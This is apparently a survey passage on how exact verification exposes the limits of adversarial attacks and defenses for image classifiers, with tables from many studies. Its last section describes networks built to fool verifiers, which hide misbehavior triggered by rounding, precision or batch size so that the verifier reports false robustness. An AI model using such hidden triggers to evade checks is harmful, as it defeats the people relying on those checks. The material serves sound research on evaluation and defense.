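An attack can miss an adversarial example even when the gradient is neither zero nor saturated. The gradient shows which small change lowers the margin fastest from the current point. Following it leads to a nearby local minimum of the margin, but the adversarial example may be near a different minimum.

### Basins of attraction

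An adversarial example's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which an attack reaches it. PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed region. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, its chance of success from one start is therefore the share of the region that lies in the basin of some adversarial example.

A network with one input s, between −1 and 1, and one ReLU shows the problem. Let its margin be

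m(s) = 0.45 + 0.25s − 2·ReLU(s − 0.6)

The margin rises from 0.2 at s = −1 to 0.6 at s = 0.6, then falls to −0.1 at s = 1. The gradient is never zero, but from any start below 0.6, PGD moves left and stops at −1, where the margin is still positive. Only starts above 0.6, which make up 20% of the region, lead to the adversarial examples, which begin at s ≈ 0.943. Ten random starts would raise the chance of success to 89%, but if only 0.1% of the region led to adversarial examples, ten starts would succeed just 1% of the time. A MILP solver doesn't depend on the starting point. It checks the case where the ReLU is on and finds the adversarial example at s = 1.

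PGD's success rate also depends on the radius. The minimal distortion in this example is 0.943, and PGD is weakest when the radius is only slightly larger than that. It succeeds from 18% of starts at radius 0.95 and from 30% at radius 1.5. At radius 2, both ends of the region are adversarial, and PGD succeeds from every start.

### Success rates near the radius

Tjeng and colleagues found the same pattern on the four MNIST versions of LP_d-CNN_A, which underwent certified training at radii from 0.1 to 0.4. They used the verifier to find each vulnerable image's minimal distortion, grouped the images by this distortion into bins 0.01 wide, and measured how often PGD succeeded from a single random start.

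PGD worked very well when the minimal distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimal distortion approached ε. At the same minimal distortion, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii, provided the distortion was well below both training radii. This is surprising because a larger radius gives the attack a larger region to search. Training at a larger radius may remove most adversarial examples over a wider area and leave them only in small regions, but the experiment did not test this.

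The experiment also doesn't show how much restarts would help. If PGD has a 50% success rate in a bin, it could have an even chance on every image, or it could always work on half the images and never on the others. Ten starts would break nearly all the images in the first case, but more starts wouldn't help in the second.

Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that as many images as possible have a minimal distortion just below ε. PGD would fail on many of these images, so the network would look robust even though each image had an adversarial example within the radius.

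Adversarial training may produce a milder version of this by accident, because it penalizes only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Bosman and colleagues often found average minimal distortions close to the training radius, where PGD is least reliable. An evaluator can check for this by raising the attack radius slightly. A steep fall in accuracy just beyond ε suggests that many images have adversarial examples near the boundary, and some may lie just inside it.

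### The handwritten 8

Gowal and colleagues looked more closely at the handwritten 8 on which their long PGD attack failed even though a MILP solver found an adversarial example. They had used certified training based on interval arithmetic for this network, so overfitting to PGD during training cannot explain the miss.

One plot shows the loss on a flat slice through the space of images. One axis runs from the original image toward the worst perturbation that PGD found, and the other runs toward the one the solver found. In this slice, the adversarial example occupies only a corner of the allowed region. If PGD's steps stay too large, the attack bounces between the edges and never lands in the corner. Shrinking the steps during the run would help.

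Over much of the slice in the plot, the gradient points toward PGD's solution rather than the solver's, so even an attack that follows the gradient accurately misses the solver's adversarial example. Smaller steps would not fix this second problem. Gowal and colleagues write that PGD's failures often combine the two problems. Their plot covers one image and two of its 784 dimensions, so it does not show how large the adversarial example's basin is.

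### Starting in the right direction

Carlini and colleagues saw similar wrong turns in the cases where the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the distance CW found.

To find out why, they moved the starting point a small step from the original image toward the adversarial example Reluplex had found. Gradient descent then reached the true minimum. Random steps did not help much, probably because a random step in 784 dimensions typically moves only about 1/28 as far in a given direction as a step aimed that way. This method can't be used as an attack, because it requires already knowing the adversarial example, but it shows that the gradients were good enough once the search began in the right place.

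When CW made a large error on an image for one target class, it often made large errors on that image for other classes too. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent initially led away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets. Attacking all nine wrong classes and keeping the closest result therefore gives less protection against error than nine independent searches would.

### Gradients that cover a wider area

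An attack can avoid stepping in the wrong direction by using information from more than one point. The interval attack in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gets this information from a relaxation. It draws a small box around the current point, computes two parallel linear functions that bound the network's output everywhere in the box, and follows the slope of these bounds instead of the ordinary gradient.

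In the one-ReLU example, suppose the box extends 0.5 to either side of the current point. At s = 0.3, the ordinary gradient is 0.25, so PGD moves left. The box reaches 0.8, where the ReLU is on, and the slope of the bounds is −0.15, so the interval attack moves right. The interval attack succeeds from every start above 0.225, or 39% of the region, compared with 20% for PGD.

The size of the box matters because the slope in a very small box is the same as the ordinary gradient, while the bounds in a very large box are too loose to guide the attack well. Wang and colleagues enlarge the box until the relaxation can no longer prove it free of adversarial examples, up to half the attack radius. After a few of these steps, they run PGD from the point reached.

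They tested the attack on three MNIST networks adversarially trained with PGD, using 1,024 test images and a radius of 0.3. Mądry's group released the convolutional network as a public challenge. The last column compares PGD's success rate with the interval attack's.

| Network | PGD success | CW success | Interval attack success | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1,024 units | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | At least 30% |
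| Fully connected, 10,240 units | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | At least 23% |
| Convolutional, 38,656 units | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | At least 38% |

The interval attack broke about 45% more images than PGD on average. (The paper's figure of 47% includes a miscalculated gain for the second network.) On the two fully connected networks, all the attacks had the same time limit, which allowed about 7,200 PGD or CW iterations on the smaller network and 42,000 on the larger one, so PGD's misses there were not simply due to a short run.

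Wang and colleagues also repeated a test by Mądry and colleagues, which started PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, on two images that the interval attack had broken and PGD had not. PGD failed from all 100,000 points, and its final losses fell in a narrow band, as in the original test. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the same points. If PGD fails from 100,000 random points, the starting points from which it would succeed probably make up less than 0.003% of the region. The two images were not a random sample, but they show that a narrow band of losses is poor evidence that PGD has come close to the maximum loss.

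Training against the interval attack is one possible response, but it is slow. On a small network, it took about 15.5 hours to reach 80% estimated robust accuracy, 47 times as long as training against PGD.

### Searching one linear region at a time

A ReLU network is linear within any region where all its units keep the same on-off states. An ordinary convex solver can find the exact nearest adversarial example within such a region, if there is one. Bastani and colleagues used this fact in 2016 but searched only the region containing the original image. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018), Croce and Hein searched many regions.

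One attack starts with an adversarial example from DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear. It then picks random points around the best adversarial examples found so far and finds the closest adversarial example within each point's linear region, where every ReLU stays either on or off. Some points are close to the current best example, and others are farther away so that the search can escape a poor local optimum. With the published settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image, while a network with 50 ReLUs can have up to 2^50 on-off patterns, or about 10^15.

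Croce and Hein compared the attacks with exact MILP answers on the first 50 MNIST test images. Network N₁ had one hidden layer of 50 units, and N₂ had layers of 50 and 15 units. The table shows how far each attack's average and worst L2 distances were above the minimum.

| Attack | N₁, average | N₁, worst | N₂, average | N₂, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-region search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
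| CW | 2.7% | 45% | 6.9% | 45% |
| L-BFGS | 27% | 129% | 1.8% | 35% |
| DeepFool | 12% | 61% | 14% | 60% |

The linear-region search found the true minimum for all 50 images on both networks, in at most about two seconds per image. CW was close on average, but its worst result on each network was 45% above the true minimum. No gradient attack was best on both networks. L-BFGS beat CW on N₂ but was far worse on N₁.

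The search's perfect score on these tiny networks doesn't mean it stays exact on larger ones. Random points are more likely to land in large regions, so the search can miss an adversarial example in a small one. Across 18 experiments, including some on larger networks with adversarial training, the method beat CW in all but one, by up to 9%. CW's distances were therefore still too high on some of the larger networks, but the remaining error is unknown without exact answers.

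### Rounding a relaxed solution

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, built an attack from a semidefinite program, a convex problem that replaces single numbers with vectors. For a network with one hidden layer, the attack represents each pixel change by a vector and solves this easier problem for all the vectors together. It then randomly rounds the vectors back to pixel changes, repeats the rounding many times and keeps the best result. Rounding can make the changes larger, so for an attack at radius 0.3 they solved the program at a radius of only 0.021.

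The new attack was tested on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units and adversarial training at radius 0.3. It broke 297 of 300 images that PGD had broken and 244 of 800 on which PGD had failed. Even without an exact verifier, this shows that the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 70% of its accuracy under PGD, give or take a few points for sampling error. The attack tried only the class that the network ranked second for each image, so trying every class might have broken more images. Each program took about 200 seconds to solve, so the test used random subsets of MNIST.

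PGD also missed adversarial examples at small radii. At radius 0.01, it broke only 138 test images. The semidefinite attack broke all of those, plus 45 of the 100 surviving images with the smallest gaps between their two highest scores. Those 100 were the most likely to be vulnerable, so the 45% rate does not apply to the whole test set.

### Branch and bound as an attack

Verifiers that use branch and bound can get candidate adversarial examples from their own relaxations. Each relaxed bound on the margin reaches its lowest value at some point in the region, and the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the real network on that point. For the one-ReLU example, the triangle relaxation gives

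m(s) ≥ 0.05 − 0.15s

This bound is lowest at s = 1, where it equals −0.1. The network's actual margin there is also −0.1, so the relaxation has found the adversarial example that PGD misses from 80% of its starts. If this point had not been adversarial, the verifier could have split the ReLU and tried again with tighter bounds.

An attacker who doesn't need a proof can skip branches that look unpromising. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a branch-and-bound attack for ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022.

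Other verifiers rely on ordinary attacks to find counterexamples. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) repeatedly runs MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, with various settings. If the attack keeps missing an adversarial example that exists, branching cannot prove robustness either, and the query may time out. With a time limit, such a verifier may therefore find few adversarial examples that a strong attack would miss.

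### When is an attack close enough?

Combining several attacks works well on small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared the smallest distortions found by a pool of seven attacks with the exact minimum on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool overestimated the minimum by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average, and its estimates tracked the exact values with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

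Small errors in distance can cause large errors in robust accuracy. Suppose an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 5% for every image. At radius 0.3, it misses the images whose true distance is between about 0.286 and 0.3. If the true distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, those are 2.4% of all images. But if 30% of the images have distances spread evenly between 0.28 and 0.30, the attack misses 21% of all images. An attack that measures distance well can therefore make a network look far more robust than it is when many of the nearest adversarial examples lie just inside the radius.

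Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an untargeted L∞ attack on a ReLU network can succeed is NP-complete. No fast attack can therefore be exact on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues covered a broader class of questions about networks, which left open whether attacks were an easier special case. Marro and Lombardi's result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the pool's small errors on ordinary networks.

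AutoAttack also combines four attacks: two versions of APGD, one that looks for the nearest adversarial example, and one that uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The variety should help when one method starts in the wrong basin, but three of the four follow gradients and can miss the same adversarial examples.

The best check on AutoAttack so far comes from the student networks that Melis and colleagues trained to be easy to certify. AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on MNIST at radius 0.3 and at most 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, and timeouts may account for some or all of the difference. AutoAttack is close to exact on some seven-layer networks, even at a radius where PGD did badly on other networks.

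That accuracy may not carry over to networks that had only adversarial training. The students' training made them easier to certify and may also have made their adversarial examples easier to find. The verifier produced no proofs for their adversarially trained teachers, so the error in AutoAttack's figures for those networks is unknown. The known errors are largest for PGD on MNIST networks at radii of 0.3 and above, where accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness, even after thousands of steps.

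## What has exact checking shown about other heuristic defenses?

Most exact checks so far have been on ReLU networks with adversarial or certified training. Researchers have also checked binarized networks, networks trained with a regularizer that enlarges their linear regions, attack detectors, and decision tree ensembles. Some of these models have no useful gradient, so surviving an ordinary gradient attack is especially weak evidence that they are robust.

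### Binarized networks

A binarized network limits its weights and the outputs of its hidden units to two values, usually +1 and −1. Engineers use binarization mainly to save memory and energy, but it can also make a network look robust. Each hidden unit outputs the sign of a sum, and the sign function is flat except at its jump, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack.

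The same jumps make these networks well suited to exact verification. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues turned a network into a formula of true-or-false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. In one example, a unit switches on when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27, where x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the unit is on unless x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. Larger units count how many inputs have the right sign and compare the count with a whole number, so the formula represents the network exactly.

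They tested a network with four hidden layers on 200 correctly classified MNIST digits with photographic backgrounds, allowing five minutes per image. At a radius of one grey level, the better of their two SAT methods proved 138 images robust and found adversarial examples for 53. At five grey levels (about 0.02), it proved only 4 robust and found adversarial examples for 112. The network was therefore fragile, but they didn't run a gradient attack to check whether its flat units hid this fragility from such attacks.

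Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, compared the two. They built a SAT solver that handles the counting conditions directly, and they trained networks with few nonzero weights and low thresholds to make the formulas easier to solve. The solver returned a definite answer for every test image. The small and large networks below use the convolutional designs of Xiao and colleagues, but with binarized weights and activations.

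| Data and radius | Network | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 93.47% | 89.29% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 80.70% | 66.42% | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 87.90% | 77.59% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 33.70% | 26.13% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 38.22% | 30.49% | 46% |
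| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 24.60% | 18.93% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy on all eight networks, by 3.8 to 14.3 percentage points. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it missed at least half of the vulnerable images on the binarized networks, compared with about 17% on the small stability network, which has ordinary weights. At radius 0.3, it missed a larger share on the stability network than on the binarized ones, so binarization is not the only cause of PGD's failures.

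Binarization did not work as a defense in any of the four settings. The small binarized network's true robust accuracy was always below the verified accuracy of the matching stability network, by at least 14 points on MNIST at 0.3. The two groups trained their networks differently, so binarization may not account for the whole gap.

The attack's substitute for the missing gradient makes a large difference. As in the attack on thermometer encoding, PGD replaces each jump with a smoother function when it computes gradients. The usual substitute, hard tanh, has slope 1 when a unit's input r is between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere, so many units still pass back no gradient. Jia and Rinard also tried the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(r), and an adaptive version, 1 − tanh²(αr), choosing α before each round of training to make PGD as successful as possible. The table shows results for the large CIFAR-10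 network at 8/255, with the same substitute used in training and in the attack.

| Substitute gradient | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 22.79% | 11.13% | 11.7 |
| Tanh | 24.98% | 14.70% | 10.3 |
| Adaptive | 24.69% | 20.08% | 4.6 |
| Adaptive, with training on the verifier's adversarial examples | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.9 |

The tanh version scored slightly higher than the adaptive version under PGD, although the adaptive network was more robust by 5.4 points. In another experiment, two large MNIST networks both scored 87.82% under PGD at radius 0.3, but their true robust accuracies were 69.04% and 72.48%.

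These exact results depend on training that made the networks easy to verify. On a large MNIST network, the solver took about 2,440 seconds per image without the penalty on high thresholds, even with a one-hour limit, and 0.005 seconds with the strongest penalty. The results also cover only one-bit weights. A network with 8-bit weights is discrete too, but each number needs more true-or-false variables, and attacks may fail on it at a different rate.

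Some networks binarize only certain layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to handle these networks.

### Enlarging the linear regions

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, trained ReLU networks so that each training image lies in a large linear region, where no unit switches on or off. They measure two distances from an image:

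- d_B is the distance to the edge of its linear region.
- d_D is the distance at which the class would change if the same linear function continued forever.

If d_D is smaller than d_B, then d_D equals the minimal distortion, because the class changes before any unit switches. If d_B is smaller, it is only a lower bound on the minimal distortion. In the earlier one-ReLU example, with margin m(s) = 0.45 + 0.25s − 2·ReLU(s − 0.6), the unit switches at s = 0.6. From s = 0, d_B is 0.6 and d_D is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, so the guaranteed lower bound is 0.6, while the minimal distortion is 0.943.

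Their regularizer, MMR, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever either distance is too short:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The constants γ_B and γ_D set the target distances. MMR is close to a certified defense because it enlarges a provable bound, but that bound is usually too small to prove robustness at a useful radius. Croce and colleagues therefore also ran the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of two minutes per image, and combined its results with relaxed proofs and attacks. The table converts their error rates for convolutional networks to accuracies. A range means some images remained undecided.

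| Data and L∞ radius | Standard training | Adversarial training | MMR | MMR and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0–26.0% | 0–97.0% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | 0–4.0% | 27.0–78.5% | 66.4–66.8% | 69.3–73.4% |
| GTSRB, 4/255 | 0.5–37.0% | 19.0–70.5% | 50.4–50.5% | 61.6–61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0–9.0% | 11.5–47.5% | 39.0–42.5% | 45.8–52.1% |

MMR made the networks far more robust than standard training did, since its lowest possible accuracy is above standard training's highest in every row. The comparison with adversarial training is undecided. Croce and colleagues write that their approach improves on adversarial training, but in all four rows the range for adversarial training overlaps the range for the combined method or extends above it.

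Large linear regions make proofs easier, but their effect on robustness depends on the dataset. Croce and colleagues trained some networks with only the second half of the penalty, which ignores the edges of the region, and compared average L2 distances. On GTSRB, the full penalty gave a fully connected network with ten hidden layers a proven average of at least 0.64, while the half penalty gave at most 0.48. On a one-layer MNIST network, the full penalty raised the proven distance from 0.35 to 0.69, but the Carlini-Wagner attack found a distance of 1.69 both times, so each true distance could be anywhere between the proven value and 1.69.

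The verifier also did badly on the MNIST network with standard training. On its own, it spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and could show only that the error rate under attack was between 1% and 100%. The combined methods, including PGD, raised the lower bound to 74%. With a short time limit, an exact verifier can find far fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

### Detectors

A detector is meant to flag adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. Its designers usually test it on examples from known attacks. If the detector and the classifier are both small ReLU networks, a verifier can encode them together and search for a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

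In *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, Joosse (2021) ran this search with Marabou on nine detectors protecting an MNIST classifier with 32 hidden units. Joosse trained the detectors on fast-gradient examples of size 0.1, then checked 200 test images at L∞ radius 0.002. Joosse also searched for false alarms, meaning nearby images that the classifier gets right but the detector rejects.

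| Detector | Layer it reads | Accuracy on fast-gradient test set | Images with an undetected adversarial example nearby | Images with a false alarm nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Input | 89.26% | 192 | 49 |
| Linear | Hidden | 69.92% | 116 | 95 |
| Linear | Output | 62.19% | 175 | 38 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | Input | 99.83% | 200 | 0 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | Hidden | 94.56% | 193 | 16 |
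| Network, 10 hidden units | Output | 87.72% | 183 | 34 |
| Network, two layers of 32 | Input | 99.99% | 200 | 0 |
| Network, two layers of 32 | Hidden | 97.85% | 196 | 7 |
| Network, two layers of 32 | Output | 92.95% | 192 | 16 |

The detector with 99.99% accuracy had an undetected adversarial example near every image. Across the nine detectors, those that missed fewer fast-gradient examples tended to have undetected adversarial examples near more images (a correlation of −0.80). Joosse concludes that the more accurate detectors had overfitted to the fast gradient method.

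The detectors may also have missed adversarial examples because the perturbations were smaller. They learned to recognize changes of 0.1, and the search allowed changes only one-fiftieth as large. A detector might miss those even if it worked well against every kind of attack at 0.1. The linear detector on the hidden layer also had the most images near a false alarm, so it may have missed fewer adversarial examples partly because it rejected more images of every kind.

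The classifier's fragility is also surprising. The thesis reports an undetected adversarial example within 0.002 of every image, so the classifier itself must fail within that distance, which is about half a grey level. Carlini and colleagues found an average targeted distance of 0.039 on the solved cases of a similarly small network. Joosse's classifier may have been unusually weak, or the queries may have contained an error. The thesis does not report running the adversarial examples back through the two networks, which would be an easy way to find out.

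Jia and Rinard checked a simpler way of rejecting inputs. Their system runs two binarized networks and rejects an image when they disagree, so an attacker has to make both give the same wrong answer. On MNIST at radius 0.3, exact checking showed that an attack could succeed on 17.21% of test images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone, but ordinary accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%. The 17.21% figure does not count attacks that only cause the system to reject a valid image.

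### Tree ensembles

The output of a tree ensemble, such as boosted trees, changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The MILP encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues keeps the comparisons in the trees consistent. If p₁ means "this pixel is below 0.3" and p₂ means "this pixel is below 0.5", the program requires p₁ ≤ p₂. Each leaf, an end point of a tree that holds a number, also has a variable, which further constraints set to 1 if the comparisons select that leaf and to 0 otherwise. The ensemble's output is the sum of the leaf variables weighted by the leaves' numbers, and the solver looks for the nearest input that changes the output's sign.

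Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on the task of telling a 2 from a 6. Their ordinary tree ensembles were very accurate but were the easiest to fool under every norm. The solver proved that these ensembles were easier to fool than the linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers. The distances for the neural network and a kernel-based classifier came only from searches that might have missed closer adversarial examples, so those two models may have been more fragile than they appeared.

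Exact checking later showed that some hardening methods work and others can backfire. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares four ways of training boosted trees on two-class problems. Adversarial training uses examples from a random search because the trees have no gradient to follow. The earlier robust method chooses thresholds that nearby points cannot easily cross. The paper's new method is a certified defense. The table gives true robust accuracy for six of the eight datasets.

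| Task and L∞ radius | Standard | Adversarial | Earlier robust method | New certified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| MNIST 1 or 5, 0.3 | 9.3% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| MNIST 2 or 6, 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Sandals or sneakers, 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Speed limit 100 or roadworks sign, 8/255 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
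| Speed limit 30 or 70 sign, 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

Both heuristic methods greatly improved robustness on the first four tasks. But on the roadworks task, where the standard trees were already hard to fool, adversarial training lowered true robust accuracy by 2.4 points and the earlier robust method lowered it by 3.7.

The certified method's bound adds up the worst reachable leaf values from each tree, even if no single input could reach all those leaves. For the 2-or-6 task, this bound is 95.9% for the trees that the certified method trained, close to the exact 96.2%, but 0% for the standard trees, whose exact figure is 10.4%. If each tree makes only one comparison, exact checking doesn't require a MILP, because the features contribute separately and an algorithm can quickly find the worst value of each.

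In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the MILP to measure distances instead. For each possible threshold, their training method finds the points an attacker could push across it and puts each one on whichever side gives the split a worse score. It then picks the threshold with the best resulting score. On four datasets, their trees' average minimal L∞ distortion was 1.7 to 5.5 times that of ordinary boosted trees, with a mean of 2.78.

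The largest gain was on the digits 2 and 6, where the distance rose from 0.061 to 0.332. A longer distance can also come from a less useful model. On ijcnn1, a dataset of engine misfires, the distance rose 1.7-fold, but accuracy fell from 97.91% to 93.65%. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 90.50% on that test set, and no attack could change its output.

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found that the time needed to verify tree ensembles exactly grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. The robust training methods that gave the best accuracy for their training time usually produced the models that took longest to verify.

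### Defenses that better attacks exposed

Gradient attacks defeated saturated networks without exact verification. The networks' designers had added a penalty that pushes hidden units into the flat parts of their response curves, and the networks then resisted the fast gradient method. In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own versions and found that the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of images on a sigmoid network. They made its units less steep while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting altered images on the original network. Accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. On a ReLU network, where the final probabilities had saturated, scaling down the last layer reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

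Brendel and Bethge did not run an exact check, and it is unclear whether anyone has since. The MILP encoding could handle the ReLU version but not the sigmoid one. A proof could add little for their ReLU network, because the attack had already shown that true robust accuracy was at most 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge could not rule out differences between their networks and the originals, so running the attack or a verifier on the original weights would have been a stronger test.

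Logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores to paired images, such as an image and its adversarial version. A 2018 paper by Marius Mosbach and colleagues found that the method can fool gradient attacks, and Croce and colleagues cite it as evidence that many proposed defenses remain open to attack. Logit pairing changes only the training loss, so a verifier could check a small ReLU network trained this way like any other. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a check.

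### Defenses that standard encodings do not reach

A random defense is robust on an image if a verifier proves robustness for every possible random draw, but a proof for one draw is not enough. A defense that resizes images in one of ten ways has only ten draws, so a verifier could also encode ten copies of the network with a shared input and check their average score, using a program with about ten times as many ReLUs.

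Continuous noise has too many possible draws for this approach. Randomized smoothing, which averages the network's predictions over noisy copies of the image, has its own statistical guarantee for L2 changes. Finlay and Oberman (2019) point out in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that it takes tens of thousands of network evaluations. An exact verifier can still check the underlying network without noise, but neither a proof nor a counterexample for that network settles whether the smoothed classifier is robust.

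For generative purification defenses such as PixelDefend, a verifier may be able to check only the classifier, not the purifier. Suppose it proves the classifier robust within 0.1 of an image. That proof covers the whole defense only if the purifier always returns an image within 0.1 of the original, for every attack within the allowed radius. This requires a separate proof, which is harder. A counterexample for the classifier alone does not refute the defense either, because the purifier might remove the attacker's change.

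A network can be too large to check exactly even if a verifier can encode all its operations. Finlay and Oberman trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors, using a penalty on large input gradients. Their simplest robustness bound divides the margin by L, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. Nobody can compute L exactly for networks this large, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from sampled gradients and a statistical model of extreme values.

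An estimate of L that is too low makes the bound too large. In the one-ReLU example, the margin at s = 0 is 0.45. Sampling only below s = 0.6 would give an estimated slope of 0.25 and a safe distance of 1.8, almost twice the true minimal distortion of 0.943. The steepest slope is 1.75, which gives a valid but conservative bound of 0.26. Modeling extreme values reduces this risk but does not remove it, and Finlay and Oberman call the result a heuristic measure. Their penalty does not change the form of an ordinary ReLU network, so a verifier could test the estimated bounds on a small network trained the same way.

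## Can the verifier itself be wrong?

A verifier that is exact in theory can still give a false verdict. Its constraints describe a network that computes with real numbers, but computers round numbers, so both the solver and the running network depart slightly from that description. Verifiers also contain programming errors.

A verifier can report a false counterexample, an image it calls adversarial but the network classifies correctly. Running the network on that image exposes the error. A verifier can also produce a false proof, declaring an image robust when the region it checked contains an adversarial example. This error is harder to catch because there is no counterexample to run through the network, and attacks may already have failed on that image.

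The evidence that PGD overstates robust accuracy consists of counterexamples, so it is easy to recheck. Verified accuracy depends on proofs, and so does the evidence that adversarial training moves adversarial examples farther away. False proofs would inflate both verified accuracy and the apparent benefit of adversarial training.

### Where rounding enters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit number holds 53. A small number can therefore vanish when a computer adds it to a large one. In 32-bit arithmetic,

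16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

because 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order matters too, since subtracting the large numbers first gives 1 in both formats. A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch.

MILP solvers introduce numerical errors. They typically accept a solution that breaks a constraint by about 10^−6, and they treat a value within about 10^−5 of an integer as an integer. In the ReLU encoding, the constraint y ≤ u·a should force y to zero when a = 0. If u is 100 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, a unit that is supposedly off can output 0.001. These tolerances admit impossible solutions, so they tend to cause false counterexamples. Rounding inside the solver can also remove real solutions, which causes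 false proofs.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a network designed to exploit rounding can make a verifier return a false proof. They tested MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. They built a tiny network with one input that had adversarial examples, and tried 8,500 versions of it. MIPVerify returned a false proof every time with all three solvers.

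They then hid a similar mechanism in an MNIST classifier, the version of LP_d-CNN_A with a true robust accuracy of 95.62% at radius 0.1. In the altered network, brightening one corner pixel by about 0.05 changed the predicted class of any image, so true robust accuracy fell to 0%. MIPVerify with Gurobi still reported 95.62%. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the change, because that pixel is black in every MNIST image.

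Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied a different problem. Even if a verifier's own arithmetic is correct, its proof applies to the real-number network, and the machine running that network may compute something else. They built five versions of the same MNIST classifier that misbehave only at a certain numerical precision or with a certain order of additions. Where the hidden behavior was active, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

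The test covered eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono) in ten configurations on 100 test images. The hidden behavior affected every image, so a verifier passed only if it certified none of them as robust.

| What triggers the hidden behavior | Tested environments where it appeared | Configurations that gave false proofs |
|---|---|---|
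| Precision | One of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the most serious because the network fails on a common type of machine and no verifier detected the failure. The last row is weaker evidence, since none of the tested environments produced the bad behavior. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover that behavior because nobody can list every order that a complex system might use. They also attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, since those verifiers aren't guaranteed to cover every order.

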